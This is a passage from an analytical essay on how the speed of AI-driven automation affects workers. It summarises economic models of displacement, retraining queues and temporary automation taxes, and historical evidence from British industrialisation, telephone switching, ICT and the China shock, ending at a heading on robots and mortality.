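The share of American employees who say they use AI at work doubled from 20 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report*. But they may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. That figure is two years old, and hours of human use are a poorer measure now that agents can work unattended.

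The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI, but a change in the wording of its question has led to some misleading comparisons. The old question asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in the summer of 2025. The new question asks about use in any business function. A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so joining the two series overstates how fast adoption has grown.

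AI use in the United States varies widely by industry, from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Firms have also adopted AI later than their own workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that the same was true of electricity and the personal computer. An employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, but a firm first has to check that the chatbot is secure and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

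The wider economy shows little effect so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. That could mean that AI isn't worth much to firms yet, or that they have adopted it without reorganizing their work around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that supporters of fast diffusion can point out that electricity also went decades without measurable productivity gains. The figures show that AI hasn't already transformed the economy, which hardly anyone claims it has, but they are much weaker evidence about the next five years.

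Software is a better test, because programmers took up coding agents early and quickly. Yet according to Narayanan's keynote, many of them have found that the agents don't seem to reduce how much work they have.

His account of the job helps explain why. He splits software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the firm can answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third three times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to 2/3 + (1/3)/3, or about 0.78, and output rises by about 29 per cent. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only 50 per cent.

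"A third" is a rough guess, but the arithmetic shows how a huge improvement in one task can lead to a modest improvement in the product. To exceed that limit, AI would also have to take over the deciding and delivering. Narayanan thinks those parts of the job are, if anything, growing as the coding shrinks.

### Fast in private, slow in institutions

Step 2 is therefore mostly right about individual use and coding. A student, a programmer or a doctor with a phone can start using a new model the week it comes out. So far it is wrong about most firms, and even more so about services such as hospitals, where law and liability keep people in charge. This makes adaptation harder, because private habits can change before a school or a regulator has collected figures on them.

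Firms may adopt AI slowly at first and then speed up. Suppose they go from using AI for 10 per cent of the tasks it can do to using it for 50 per cent. If AI can do 30 per cent of all tasks, this change automates another 12 per cent of all tasks. If firms wait until AI can do 80 per cent, the same change automates another 32 per cent. Waiting would give workers more years to prepare, but each year could make the eventual reorganisation larger.

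## Why the speed of a change can do harm of its own

If firms put off reorganising for years and then all do it together, the same number of workers may lose their jobs, but in a shorter time. According to step 3 of the argument, concentrating the losses in this way does lasting harm of its own.

Suppose a town loses 1,000 clerical jobs, and its college can retrain 200 people a year. If the jobs disappear evenly over five years, everyone can start a course straight away. If they all disappear at once, the last 200 people wait four years for a place, and some of them will stop looking for work before then. The town's offices end up with the same software either way, but fewer people have jobs after the fast change.

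### A queue for retraining

The Argentine economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, turns this intuition into a model. He compares economies that end up automating the same share of their work at different speeds. Let ī be that final share, and let *a* be the fraction of it that firms have automated so far. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

The parameter κ sets the speed. Adoption starts slowly because few firms have begun, and ends slowly because little is left to automate. It is fastest at the halfway point, where a(1 − a) is a quarter. Each task in the model employs one worker, so the largest share of the workforce that loses its work in any one year is

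īκ/4

Doubling the speed doubles this peak, although the total number of displaced workers doesn't change.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. Each year a proportion ρ of the people in the queue retrain and move to work that AI can't do, while a proportion μ give up and leave the labour force for good. The queue, U, therefore changes at the rate

dU/dt = īκa(1 − a) − (ρ + μ)U

The queue stops growing once as many people leave it as join it. Even if nobody gives up, it can't exceed īκ/4ρ.

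Take two economies that each automate 30 per cent of their work (ī = 0.3), and in which retraining takes two years on average (ρ = 0.5):

| | Slow (κ = 0.2) | Fast (κ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the middle 80 per cent of adoption | 22 years | 5.5 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 1.5% | 6% |
| Upper limit on the queue, share of workforce | 3% | 12% |

The queue takes time to fill, so it stays below the limit. If nobody gave up, it would peak at about 2.9 per cent of the workforce in the slow economy and about 9 per cent in the fast one, on top of ordinary unemployment. The peak depends on the ratio of κ to ρ, so the fast economy's queue would stay as short as the slow one's only if retraining took six months on average instead of two years.

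People in the queue give up for two reasons. One is crowding, which Levy Yeyati measures by *q*, the number of new arrivals divided by the number who retrain. The other is pay. Retrained workers compete for a fixed set of tasks and push down the wage, *w*, so there is less to gain from staying in the queue. In his main simulation, the rate at which people give up is

μ = 0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w

with a minimum of zero, and with *w* starting at 1. When arrivals match retraining and wages haven't moved, nobody leaves. When arrivals run at twice the rate of retraining and wages have fallen by a tenth, people give up at a rate of 12.5 per cent a year, compared with the 20 per cent a year at which they retrain in that simulation.

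Levy Yeyati derives four results. A faster transition raises peak unemployment and the number of people who leave work permanently. It lowers wages in the remaining jobs during the transition but raises them in the long run, because fewer people are left to compete for those jobs. The best speed for society is lower than the one firms choose. A firm that replaces its clerks saves their wages, but it doesn't bear the losses of other displaced workers, who face a more crowded queue, or of people who never work again.

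He simulates a slow transition (κ = 0.15), in which the middle 80 per cent of adoption takes 29 years, and a fast one (κ = 1), in which it takes just over four. In both cases firms automate 35 per cent of work. Labour force participation starts at 100 per cent in the model and falls to 93.2 per cent in the slow economy and 85.3 per cent in the fast one. About 19 per cent of displaced workers never return to work after the slow transition, compared with 42 per cent after the fast one. From about year 33, however, wages are higher in the fast economy, so a comparison based on wages alone would favour the economy with more people out of work.

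Levy Yeyati concludes that the better an economy is at retraining people, the faster it should automate. He recommends building retraining capacity first and then letting adoption speed up. Training places do much more good if they open before arrivals peak, because people are most likely to give up when the system is most crowded. Employers can also shorten the queue by retraining displaced staff themselves. If they retrained half, peak arrivals in the fast economy above would fall from 6 to 3 per cent of the workforce a year.

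### What the result depends on

The model's weakest assumption is that crowding makes people give up more often. Because ρ is the proportion of the queue that retrains each year, a displaced worker is as likely to retrain in a long queue as in a short one. If people also gave up at a constant rate, the same share of displaced workers would leave for good however fast the change happened. Speed does permanent harm in the model only because crowding and low wages raise the rate at which people give up. Levy Yeyati checks his figure for wages against research on American workers exposed to Chinese imports, but he leaves the main empirical test to later work.

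But real colleges have limited places, which would make speed matter more. Suppose the two economies in the table had places for 3 per cent of the workforce each year. The slow economy would never fill them. In the fast one, the waiting list would reach about 8 per cent of the workforce, and the last people to join it would wait more than two and a half years. So the mechanism is plausible, even if the formula is rough.

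Permanent exit is a strong assumption. Nobody in the model retires or enters the workforce, so the gap in participation lasts forever. In a real economy, a 50-year-old who gives up would reach retirement age within 15 or 20 years, and younger people would have trained for something else. The harm would last for the rest of that person's working life, but the economy would eventually recover. Retirement also makes slow transitions easier than in the model, because employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who retire. If 2 per cent of workers retire each year, more than a third of the original workforce leaves over 22 years but only about a tenth over five and a half.

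Levy Yeyati also assumes that a faster transition brings a fixed gain sooner. If early adoption led to further inventions or paid for better retraining, an economy that adopted AI slowly could lose output permanently. He also leaves out most of the effect of rising output on wages, and acknowledges that this overstates the case for intervention.

He estimates that the best speed is κ = 0.36, at which the middle 80 per cent of adoption takes about 12 years. He contrasts this with a market speed of 0.9, but that figure is only illustrative, and the range he takes from surveys of AI adoption, 0.3 to 0.6, includes his best speed. His estimate also depends on treating a year of permanent exit as five times as bad as a year of unemployment, on top of the lost output. So the model shows how firms could automate too fast, but not that they are.

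The most important assumption for human-level AI is that there are jobs to retrain for. In the model, AI takes over a fixed share of tasks and then stops, and the remaining tasks absorb everyone who retrains, at a lower wage. If all displaced workers retrain, the wage formula gives a fall of 25 per cent when firms automate 35 per cent of work, and 78 per cent when they automate 90 per cent. These are not forecasts, because the formula ignores the extra output that would push wages up. But with 90 per cent of work automated, the size of the change matters far more than its speed.

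Levy Yeyati addresses part of this problem in an extension where the economy also creates new tasks for people. The faster it creates them, the weaker the case for slowing AI down. But there also have to be enough new tasks to employ the people who need them. If AI can also do the new tasks, a slower transition gives people more years of pay but no new work to retrain for.

### Workers who cannot borrow

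Speed can do harm even if every displaced worker eventually finds another job. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from two difficulties that displaced workers face. Moving to a new occupation takes time, and in the meantime banks won't lend them much against their expected future pay.

Suppose slower automation would give a displaced clerk $1,000 more this year but $1,200 less five years from now. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, that $1,200 is worth $1,087 today, so a clerk with savings or access to credit would lose from the delay. But a clerk who is behind on the rent and can't get a loan may badly need the $1,000 now. Firms choose how fast to automate by discounting their profits at the market interest rate, and they ignore that their choice cuts workers' pay just when those workers can't borrow.

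Beraja and Zorzi prove that the result is almost always inefficient. A government could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off by taxing automation and limiting how many people move into the other occupations, which protects wages there. This claim is stronger than saying the winners ought to share their gains, because it applies even if the government doesn't care about inequality.

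To estimate the size of the effect, they fit a larger model to the automation of routine work in the United States since 1980. In this model the government's only tool is a tax on investment in automation, so some people lose. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without the tax and in 22 under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, reaches roughly 7 per cent after a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80 per cent rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent, for an overall gain of 0.20 per cent.

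That is a small gain from holding back a technology for years, and the estimate is sensitive to how the model is built. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft put the gain at 4 per cent, twenty times the published figure.

The gain from slowing automation may or may not be larger for AI. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation helps more when the wages of affected and unaffected workers diverge faster than they did after 1980, so a quick transition would strengthen their case. But in their 2023 draft, they point out that AI for processing language tends to affect skilled workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily. Credit can get a lawyer who owns a house through two bad years, but probably not a call-centre worker with no savings.

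### A tax that falls to zero

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also recommend a temporary tax, but on grounds of fairness. The economy in their model has no inefficiency for a tax to correct. Its workers start out equal, and then a new technology cuts the wages of some and raises the wages of the rest. An extra dollar does more good for someone whose pay has just fallen, so a government that gives equal weight to everyone's welfare has a reason to soften the fall.

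Their formula for the best tax has a term for each group of workers. For those in the affected jobs, the term is the product of three numbers:

(wages still paid in those jobs ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers) × (percentage fall in their wage for each 1 per cent more of the technology)

Suppose that affected workers still earn $100 billion a year and firms spend $100 billion on the machines that replace them. A dollar is worth 20 per cent more to these workers than to the average person, and 1 per cent more machinery lowers their wage by 0.3 per cent. The term is the ratio of wages to machine spending multiplied by these two effects, so it equals 1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Twenty years later, most of the workers have changed jobs or retired. Wages in the old jobs have fallen to $25 billion, spending on machines has risen to $300 billion, and the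 same calculation gives 0.5 per cent. The full formula adds a similar term for the workers whose wages rise, but the whole tax still falls to zero, because propping up wages in the old jobs helps no one once everybody has left them.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. Workers left those jobs for better ones at a rate of only 2.7 per cent a year, so without retirements half would still have been in them after about 26 years. The best tax starts between 7 and 16 per cent, depending on how well people can borrow, save and share risks, and then declines. In the version with the lowest tax, it falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010.

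Without a tax, automation lowers the welfare of affected workers by 1 to 3 per cent and raises that of everyone else by about 8 per cent. The tax raises affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2. When workers can save, the best policy is to hold back the technology almost entirely for the first four or five years. This has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance, so that people can save and start looking for other work.

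A tax on automation protects wages in declining jobs, but it also gives people a reason to stay in them. When Lehr and Restrepo include this effect in their model, the tax has to fall faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy by 2020 to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

The same formulas apply to economic reforms. Colombia cut its average effective tariff by 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a sudden cut would have been right only if workers in the formerly protected industries had moved to other jobs at a rate of about 20 per cent a year. They estimate the actual rate at 3 per cent.

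### What delay costs

One objection to slowing a useful technology is that it delays the benefits. The models count lost output, but they use technologies whose benefits arrived slowly. In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, consumption grows by only 5.3 per cent in the first 40 years. Postponing a gain of that size by a year loses about 5 per cent of one year's consumption. If human-level AI doubled consumption, a year's delay would lose a whole year's worth. The harm to displaced workers might also be much greater, so the larger benefit doesn't settle whether to slow AI, but the published tax rates and speeds can't simply be applied to it.

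Some benefits of AI are also urgent. If AI led to a cure for a disease, a later pension for displaced clerks would do nothing for the patients who died while the cure was delayed. This is a good argument against slowing everything at once, but a weaker one against a tax on replacing clerks, which need not affect medical research.

Lehr and Restrepo's results support this distinction between slowing a technology's use and slowing its invention. They find that if automation technology itself had advanced 50 per cent more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower, even with no tax in place. A small tax prevents only the automation that was barely worth doing. If replacing a clerk would have saved a firm $1,000 a year, and the tax stops it, the economy loses that $1,000. Slower invention also leaves firms with worse or more expensive versions of the machines that would have saved millions,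 and unlike a tax, it raises no revenue. In their model, faster invention always increases welfare once the best tax is in place, because the government can use the tax to slow adoption as much as it wants. The economic case for gradual adoption therefore doesn't justify slowing AI research, though there may be safety reasons to do so that these models leave out.

It may be hard to tax only the uses of AI that replace people. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge in their 2023 draft that these are harder to identify than, say, automated checkouts. The same program might replace a junior lawyer in one firm and help one work faster in another. A government could avoid this problem by taxing layoffs rather than software, and Beraja and Zorzi suggest higher severance pay or payroll taxes for firms that automate jobs away. It could also start by cutting subsidies for automation, as South Korea did when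 it reduced a tax credit.

### Paying people instead

A government could also let firms automate at full speed and compensate the people who lose. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would be better, and that there would be no reason to tax the technology, if the government could direct transfers only to displaced workers.

Those workers are hard to identify. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, has to establish in each case that trade was the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lost to such disruptions. More general benefits reach more people but cost more, because they also go to many people whom the technology hasn't harmed. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government facing the automation of routine jobs should raise income taxes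 by only about one percentage point to fund more generous benefits, and should keep the tax on automation.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay each displaced worker an average of $19,116 in wage supplements, counted as a single sum at the start, to help them as much as their proposed tax does. The total is about $1.1 trillion, roughly 40 times the Trade Adjustment Assistance budget on the same basis, though that comparison mainly shows how little the United States has chosen to spend. They conclude that compensation could be expensive, but a rich country could afford it. The average payment is less than four months of average earnings in the model, and the total, which would be spread over decades, is about 16 per cent of what all workers earn in one year.

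Compensation may also work better for AI than it did for earlier automation. General benefits were poorly suited to the loss of routine jobs because most of the money would have gone to people who were doing fine. If AI displaced most workers, far less of the money would go to people who didn't need it. The case for delay would then depend more on how quickly a government could set up the payments. If a government needed three years to pass a law and build a payment system, it would have reason to slow adoption until then, even if it planned to rely on compensation afterwards.

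Such a delay is useful only if it ends. Displaced workers have good reason to lobby to keep a temporary tax, and so do firms that don't want to face automated competitors. Colombia's government had planned to open trade gradually, but moved fast partly because it feared that opponents would stop a slow reform before it was finished.

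## Wages and work in past technology transitions

Levy Yeyati predicts that a fast transition will push more people out of work permanently, a claim that needs checking against real transitions. Economists have tracked wages and employment through several, and the speed of the transition explains only part of what they found.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described an England whose industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, concludes that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

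The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow although output per worker rose by about a fifth. Somebody who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to improve. Capital owners' share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half, and landowners' share also fell.

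Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. Most industries needed a roughly fixed amount of equipment for each worker, and every new job in a town also needed housing and infrastructure. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only about 2 per cent.

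Suppose a town has 100 weavers and 60 power looms, and each loom needs one weaver. If better looms double what a weaver can make, the owners can keep most of the gain, because 40 other weavers want those jobs. Once the owners have used their profits to expand to 110 looms, they have to compete for the 100 weavers, and pay rises. In Allen's model, capitalists save about 20 per cent of their profits, landlords save about 14 per cent of their rents and workers save nothing, so the high profits earned while wages stagnated funded the investment that later raised wages.

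Allen chose the model's productivity growth to match Britain's output and took the division of income in 1770 and 1860 from historical figures, so the model was bound to match those. But he did not set the date when wages would start to rise, and the model reproduces it well.

Other historians blame the pause on expensive food. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised prices early in the century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen replies that his model produces the pause without these events, so they may have been incidental. His result shows that a capital shortage could have been enough to cause the pause, but expensive food may still have made it worse.

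Historians also dispute the figures. The economic historian Gregory Clark built his own wage and output series, which show faster wage growth and slower output growth, and concluded that workers gained more than anyone else. Allen finds neither series convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer data and agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what earnings could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little.

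Both of Crafts's findings can be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. Suppose a spinner produces 20 per cent more yarn, the price of yarn stays the same and the mill raises her pay by 20 per cent. The owner's share of sales hasn't changed. But if her rent and bread also cost 20 per cent more, she can't buy more than before. Allen had checked for this by calculating shares in the prices of the time, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. He and Crafts disagree about whether employers took the gain, but both find that workers waited decades for much of it.

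The pause in wage growth fits poorly with the claim that fast technical change does harm, because wages did worse when progress was slower. Allen estimates that technical progress added 0.69 per cent a year to productivity between 1800 and 1830, when wages stood still, and 0.94 per cent a year over the next thirty years, when wages were rising. He attributes the pause to investment lagging behind technology, and says it ended when investment caught up.

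### Telephone operators

An average wage can stay flat while handloom weavers lose their livelihoods and mechanics prosper, so researchers have to follow individual workers to find out what happens to those a machine replaces. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does this for American telephone operators.

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, by then the country's largest employer, later replaced most local operators with rotary dials and mechanical switches. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. After a city's changeover, the number of young women working there as operators dropped by 50 to 80 per cent.

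Similar cities switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare 261 smaller cities that switched before the 1940 census with almost 2,600 that did not.

The operators were hard to trace because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' online family trees to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. That was only about one operator in six, so they weighted the sample to resemble the rest. They compared these women with operators in cities that kept manual switchboards, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

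Automation made operators over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later, while the effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 percentage points more likely and lowered the typical pay of their occupations by about 5 per cent.

Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and the remaining 27 were in neither group. Many of the 33 had been unemployed for a time and were now working for lower pay.

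Women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T recruited most of its operators, and found no fall in the share who had jobs. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8 points. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs with similar pay. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and on average their occupations paid about 2 per cent less.

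The finding that employment did not fall is uncertain. The operator jobs that disappeared were equal to 0.66 per cent of all the women in the group, and the estimated change in the group's employment rate is +0.03 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes a fall of 0.66 points, which is what would have happened if nothing had replaced the lost jobs. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work is better evidence that these women found other work.

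Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Perhaps doctors and lawyers had already wanted stenographers but couldn't compete with the telephone company for them. But in the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the changeover.

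AT&T automated its telephone service suddenly in each city but slowly across the country. It had put 32 per cent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and did not finish until 1978.

### Old skills and new jobs

A young woman who might have become an operator could instead become a typist with much the same schooling. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that this kind of similarity between jobs determines how quickly an economy adjusts. They compare the new manufacturing methods of the early twentieth century, such as electric power and assembly lines, with the information and communication technology that spread after 1980. Using American census data on men aged 16 to 64, they measure whether occupations grew faster than others over the next forty years if they were concentrated in the industries that used each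 technology most.

After 1900, men moved quickly into manufacturing occupations, where employment had grown strongly by 1920, while manufacturing wages rose little relative to other wages. After 1980, pay in the occupations that used information and communications technology most rose within a decade, but their share of employment did not grow until after 2000. Over forty years, this shift in employment was only about half as large as the earlier shift into manufacturing. Slow adoption of computers can't easily explain the difference, because it would have given employers no reason to raise pay so soon. Employers seem to have wanted more workers for these occupations than they could find.

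Age mattered much more in the second transition than in the first. After 1900, the response of men under 30 was 21 per cent larger than that of men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, it was 124 per cent larger, and the response of the older men was too small to distinguish from zero. Adão and colleagues found a similar age gap in recent data from all 17 developed countries they examined.

To see whether skills explain the difference, they measure how far apart two occupations are. They divide the work into manual, routine and cognitive tasks. If xᵥ is the weight of task type v in one occupation and yᵥ is its weight in the other, the distance between them is

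D = Σ xᵥ log(xᵥ / yᵥ)

where the sum runs over the three types. Suppose a craftsman's work is 60 per cent manual, 30 per cent routine and 10 per cent cognitive, and a factory machinist's is 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The distance is about 0.02. If a programmer's work is 10 per cent manual, 20 per cent routine and 70 per cent cognitive, the distance from the craftsman is about 1.

By this measure, the occupations that benefited from ICT were much further from the rest of the economy than the manufacturing occupations had been. Among the ICT occupations, exposure to the technology raised employment less and wages more in those furthest from other work, as one would expect if outsiders found these jobs hard to enter.

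The comparison has limits. Adão and colleagues lack records of what jobs involved in 1900, so they apply recent task measures to the old occupations. The comparison also covers only two transitions, and many other things changed between them. Some of those differences should have made the earlier adjustment harder, though, since many of the new factory workers had to move from the countryside to a city.

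A "fast" transition here means one in which workers moved quickly into the new jobs, which was good for them. The ICT transition was slow because older men mostly stayed out of the growing occupations, so higher pay went to the few who already had the skills and the wider gains were delayed. Adão and colleagues simulate an economy in which a 1 per cent rise in relative pay immediately raises relative employment in the new jobs by 3 per cent. In that economy, the welfare loss from slow adjustment is a third smaller than in one where existing workers cannot move at all. But they studied the occupations that grew, so their results don't show what happened to people whose work was taken over by computers.

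In a later summary of their research, Adão and colleagues suggest that the adjustment to AI could be quick or slow. It may be quick because people can use language models with the skills they already have. But more advanced applications might need specialised skills and favour the young, as ICT did. Both possibilities assume that AI increases the demand for some kind of human work.

### The China shock

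American competition with Chinese factories is a test case for a fast shock, though the cause was trade rather than technology. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. China's exports then grew rapidly, which put entire American industries, including textiles and furniture, under pressure. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, date the end of the surge to 2010 and follow its effects until 2019. They compare commuting zones (areas within which people both live and work) that faced more import competition with zones that faced less.

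Over the whole period, import competition lowered the share of the population employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the actual decline. Other work replaced very few of the lost jobs. Autor and colleagues calculate that for every 100 manufacturing jobs lost on balance, the number of people in work fell by about 86. Few people moved away, and they found that earnings fell more among low-wage workers. Cheaper imports benefited consumers, but even with a generous allowance for that, they report that average real incomes seem to have fallen in many zones.

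These effects were still present in 2019, nine years after the surge ended. People who were 16 in 2010 were 25 by then, but the arrival of new workers had not restored employment in the exposed areas the way it seems to have after the telephone changeovers. The study measures places, not individuals, so it doesn't show whether the people without jobs in 2019 were former factory workers or school-leavers.

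It is hard to say how much of this harm came from speed, because the shock was both fast and concentrated in towns that depended on one or two industries. Autor and colleagues compare it with the loss of American coal jobs since the 1980s and find similar kinds of effects, though of different sizes. If a decades-long decline can also leave an area with too few jobs, geographical concentration may matter as much as speed.

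Trade also harms a town in ways that automation may not. When a furniture factory closes because of imports, the town loses the factory's orders to local suppliers as well as its jobs. A factory that installs robots keeps producing there and keeps some of its staff, so automating a factory may harm a town less than the China shock would suggest. The China shock is a closer match for a call centre that shuts because software in a distant data centre answers its calls.

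### Who lost, and for how long

| Transition | Who lost or missed out | For how long | People who started work later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialisation | Wage earners in general | About sixty years | Wages outgrew output after 1840 |
| Telephone switching | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | At least a decade for many | About as likely to work, but some in worse-paid jobs |
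| ICT | Older men, who rarely entered the growing occupations | Throughout the forty years studied | Moved into the new occupations, mostly after 2000 |
| Chinese imports | Manufacturing areas, especially low-wage workers | At least nine years after the surge ended | No full recovery in local employment by 2019 |

In the telephone and ICT transitions, the economy adjusted largely because young people took different jobs than their elders had. Many older people never adjusted. This fits Levy Yeyati's prediction that some displaced workers leave the workforce for good, even if new workers later restore the employment rate.

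Not all of these cases count as social degradation. The operators' losses were serious but fell on a small group. The China shock comes closer, at least in the areas it hit hardest. On wages alone, the Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because average British wages did not fall, though they took two generations to rise.

British industrialisation and the growth of Chinese imports are also exceptions to the rule that the young do well. In Britain, even people born well after industrialisation began spent much of their working lives waiting for better pay. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, employment stayed low even after a new generation reached working age.

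### How far the past is a guide

In each case where workers recovered, there was still work that machines could not do. Employers could hire would-be operators as secretaries because no machine could take dictation. In Allen's account, investment eventually raised wages because the new equipment needed people to run it. If the looms in the example above had needed no weavers, the owners could have built a thousand of them without competing for workers.

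Human-level AI could do most mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Past recoveries are therefore poor evidence that workers would recover from it. Evidence about past losses is more applicable, because a 40-year-old who loses the job she trained for is in much the same position either way, though her prospects are worse if a machine can also do her next job.

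These studies also can't separate the speed of a change from its size. A good test would compare two similar towns that lose the same share of their jobs, one in a year and the other over ten years. The closest case is the telephone changeovers, which smaller cities usually made all at once and cities with more than 100,000 people made in stages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in young women's employment in either group, which suggests that speed made little difference to new entrants. But large cities also offer more kinds of work, and the results for existing operators come only from the smaller cities.

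The operators' case was also small, since a changeover eliminated only about 2 per cent of the jobs held by one group of young women. In the earlier retraining example, 6 per cent of the fast economy's entire workforce lose their jobs in the peak year. A town that can find new jobs for a few dozen women might not manage it for thousands of people every year.

The best-recorded transitions happened in countries that survived them. Allen could calculate British wages over more than a century, and Feigenbaum and Gross could trace telephone operators across US censuses, because both countries kept their institutions and records. A state that collapses stops holding censuses, so its figures may end just when the damage is worst.

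Even good records omit some workers. Adão and colleagues' figures cover only men. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so the evidence on telephone operators is mainly about white women, who had more choice of other work than Black women did. The British wage series excludes the Indian weavers who had to compete with British mills.

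## Health, trust and political order in past transitions

People can keep their jobs through a transition and still die younger or lose their democracy. Historians and economists have looked for such harms in cases including industrial cities, the former Soviet Union and the early years of radio. In nearly every case something else happened at the same time, such as an epidemic or a change of government, so it is hard to tell what effect the speed of change had.

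### Industrial cities

By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in settlements of 2,500 or more. Szreter and Mooney (1998) argued in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* that the growth of the northern industrial towns had been deadly. They estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people was 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s. Szreter blamed politics, because the new towns lacked experienced administrations and ratepayers who wanted low bills neglected housing, vaccination and sewers. He also argued that rapid economic growth always brings disruption and deprivation, which can damage health.

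The evidence for a sudden collapse is weak. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that the estimate for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and that for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She therefore looked at deaths of children aged one to four in a wider range of places. These rose in the 1830s, but in the countryside as well. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday between 1825 and 1837 died before their fifth. In the surrounding area, the figure was 86 for 1838 to 1844. The second figure covers a larger area, which may explain some of the difference, but that area was hardly more urban.

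The 1840s do not stand out in the large towns either. In Manchester, 274 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1838–44, and 242 in the 1860s. In Liverpool the figure stayed at about 300, and in Birmingham it rose from 191 to 204. Davenport suspects scarlet fever, which became more lethal around 1830 and milder after about 1870, apparently because the bacterium itself changed. British towns had also grown very fast between 1780 and 1820 without a rise in mortality. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, and she defended them in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*.

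Crowding in towns killed people whether or not it got worse. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people die each year in the countryside and 30 in the towns. If the share living in towns rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the national death rate rises from 23 to 25 per 1,000, although neither place has become less healthy. A slower move to the towns would lead to the same death rate, unless the towns used the extra time to build sewers.

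Height is another measure of health, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow into shorter adults. The economic historian John Komlos, in *Shrinking in a Growing Economy?* (1998), found that people in several European countries and the United States became shorter as their economies began to industrialise, even though average incomes were rising. He attributed this partly to food becoming more expensive relative to manufactured goods. But the size of the decline is in doubt, because much of the evidence comes from army recruits, and Britain's army relied on volunteers. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that if better civilian jobs drew tall, healthy men away from the army, recruits would have become shorter even if the population hadn't.

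### Robots and American deaths

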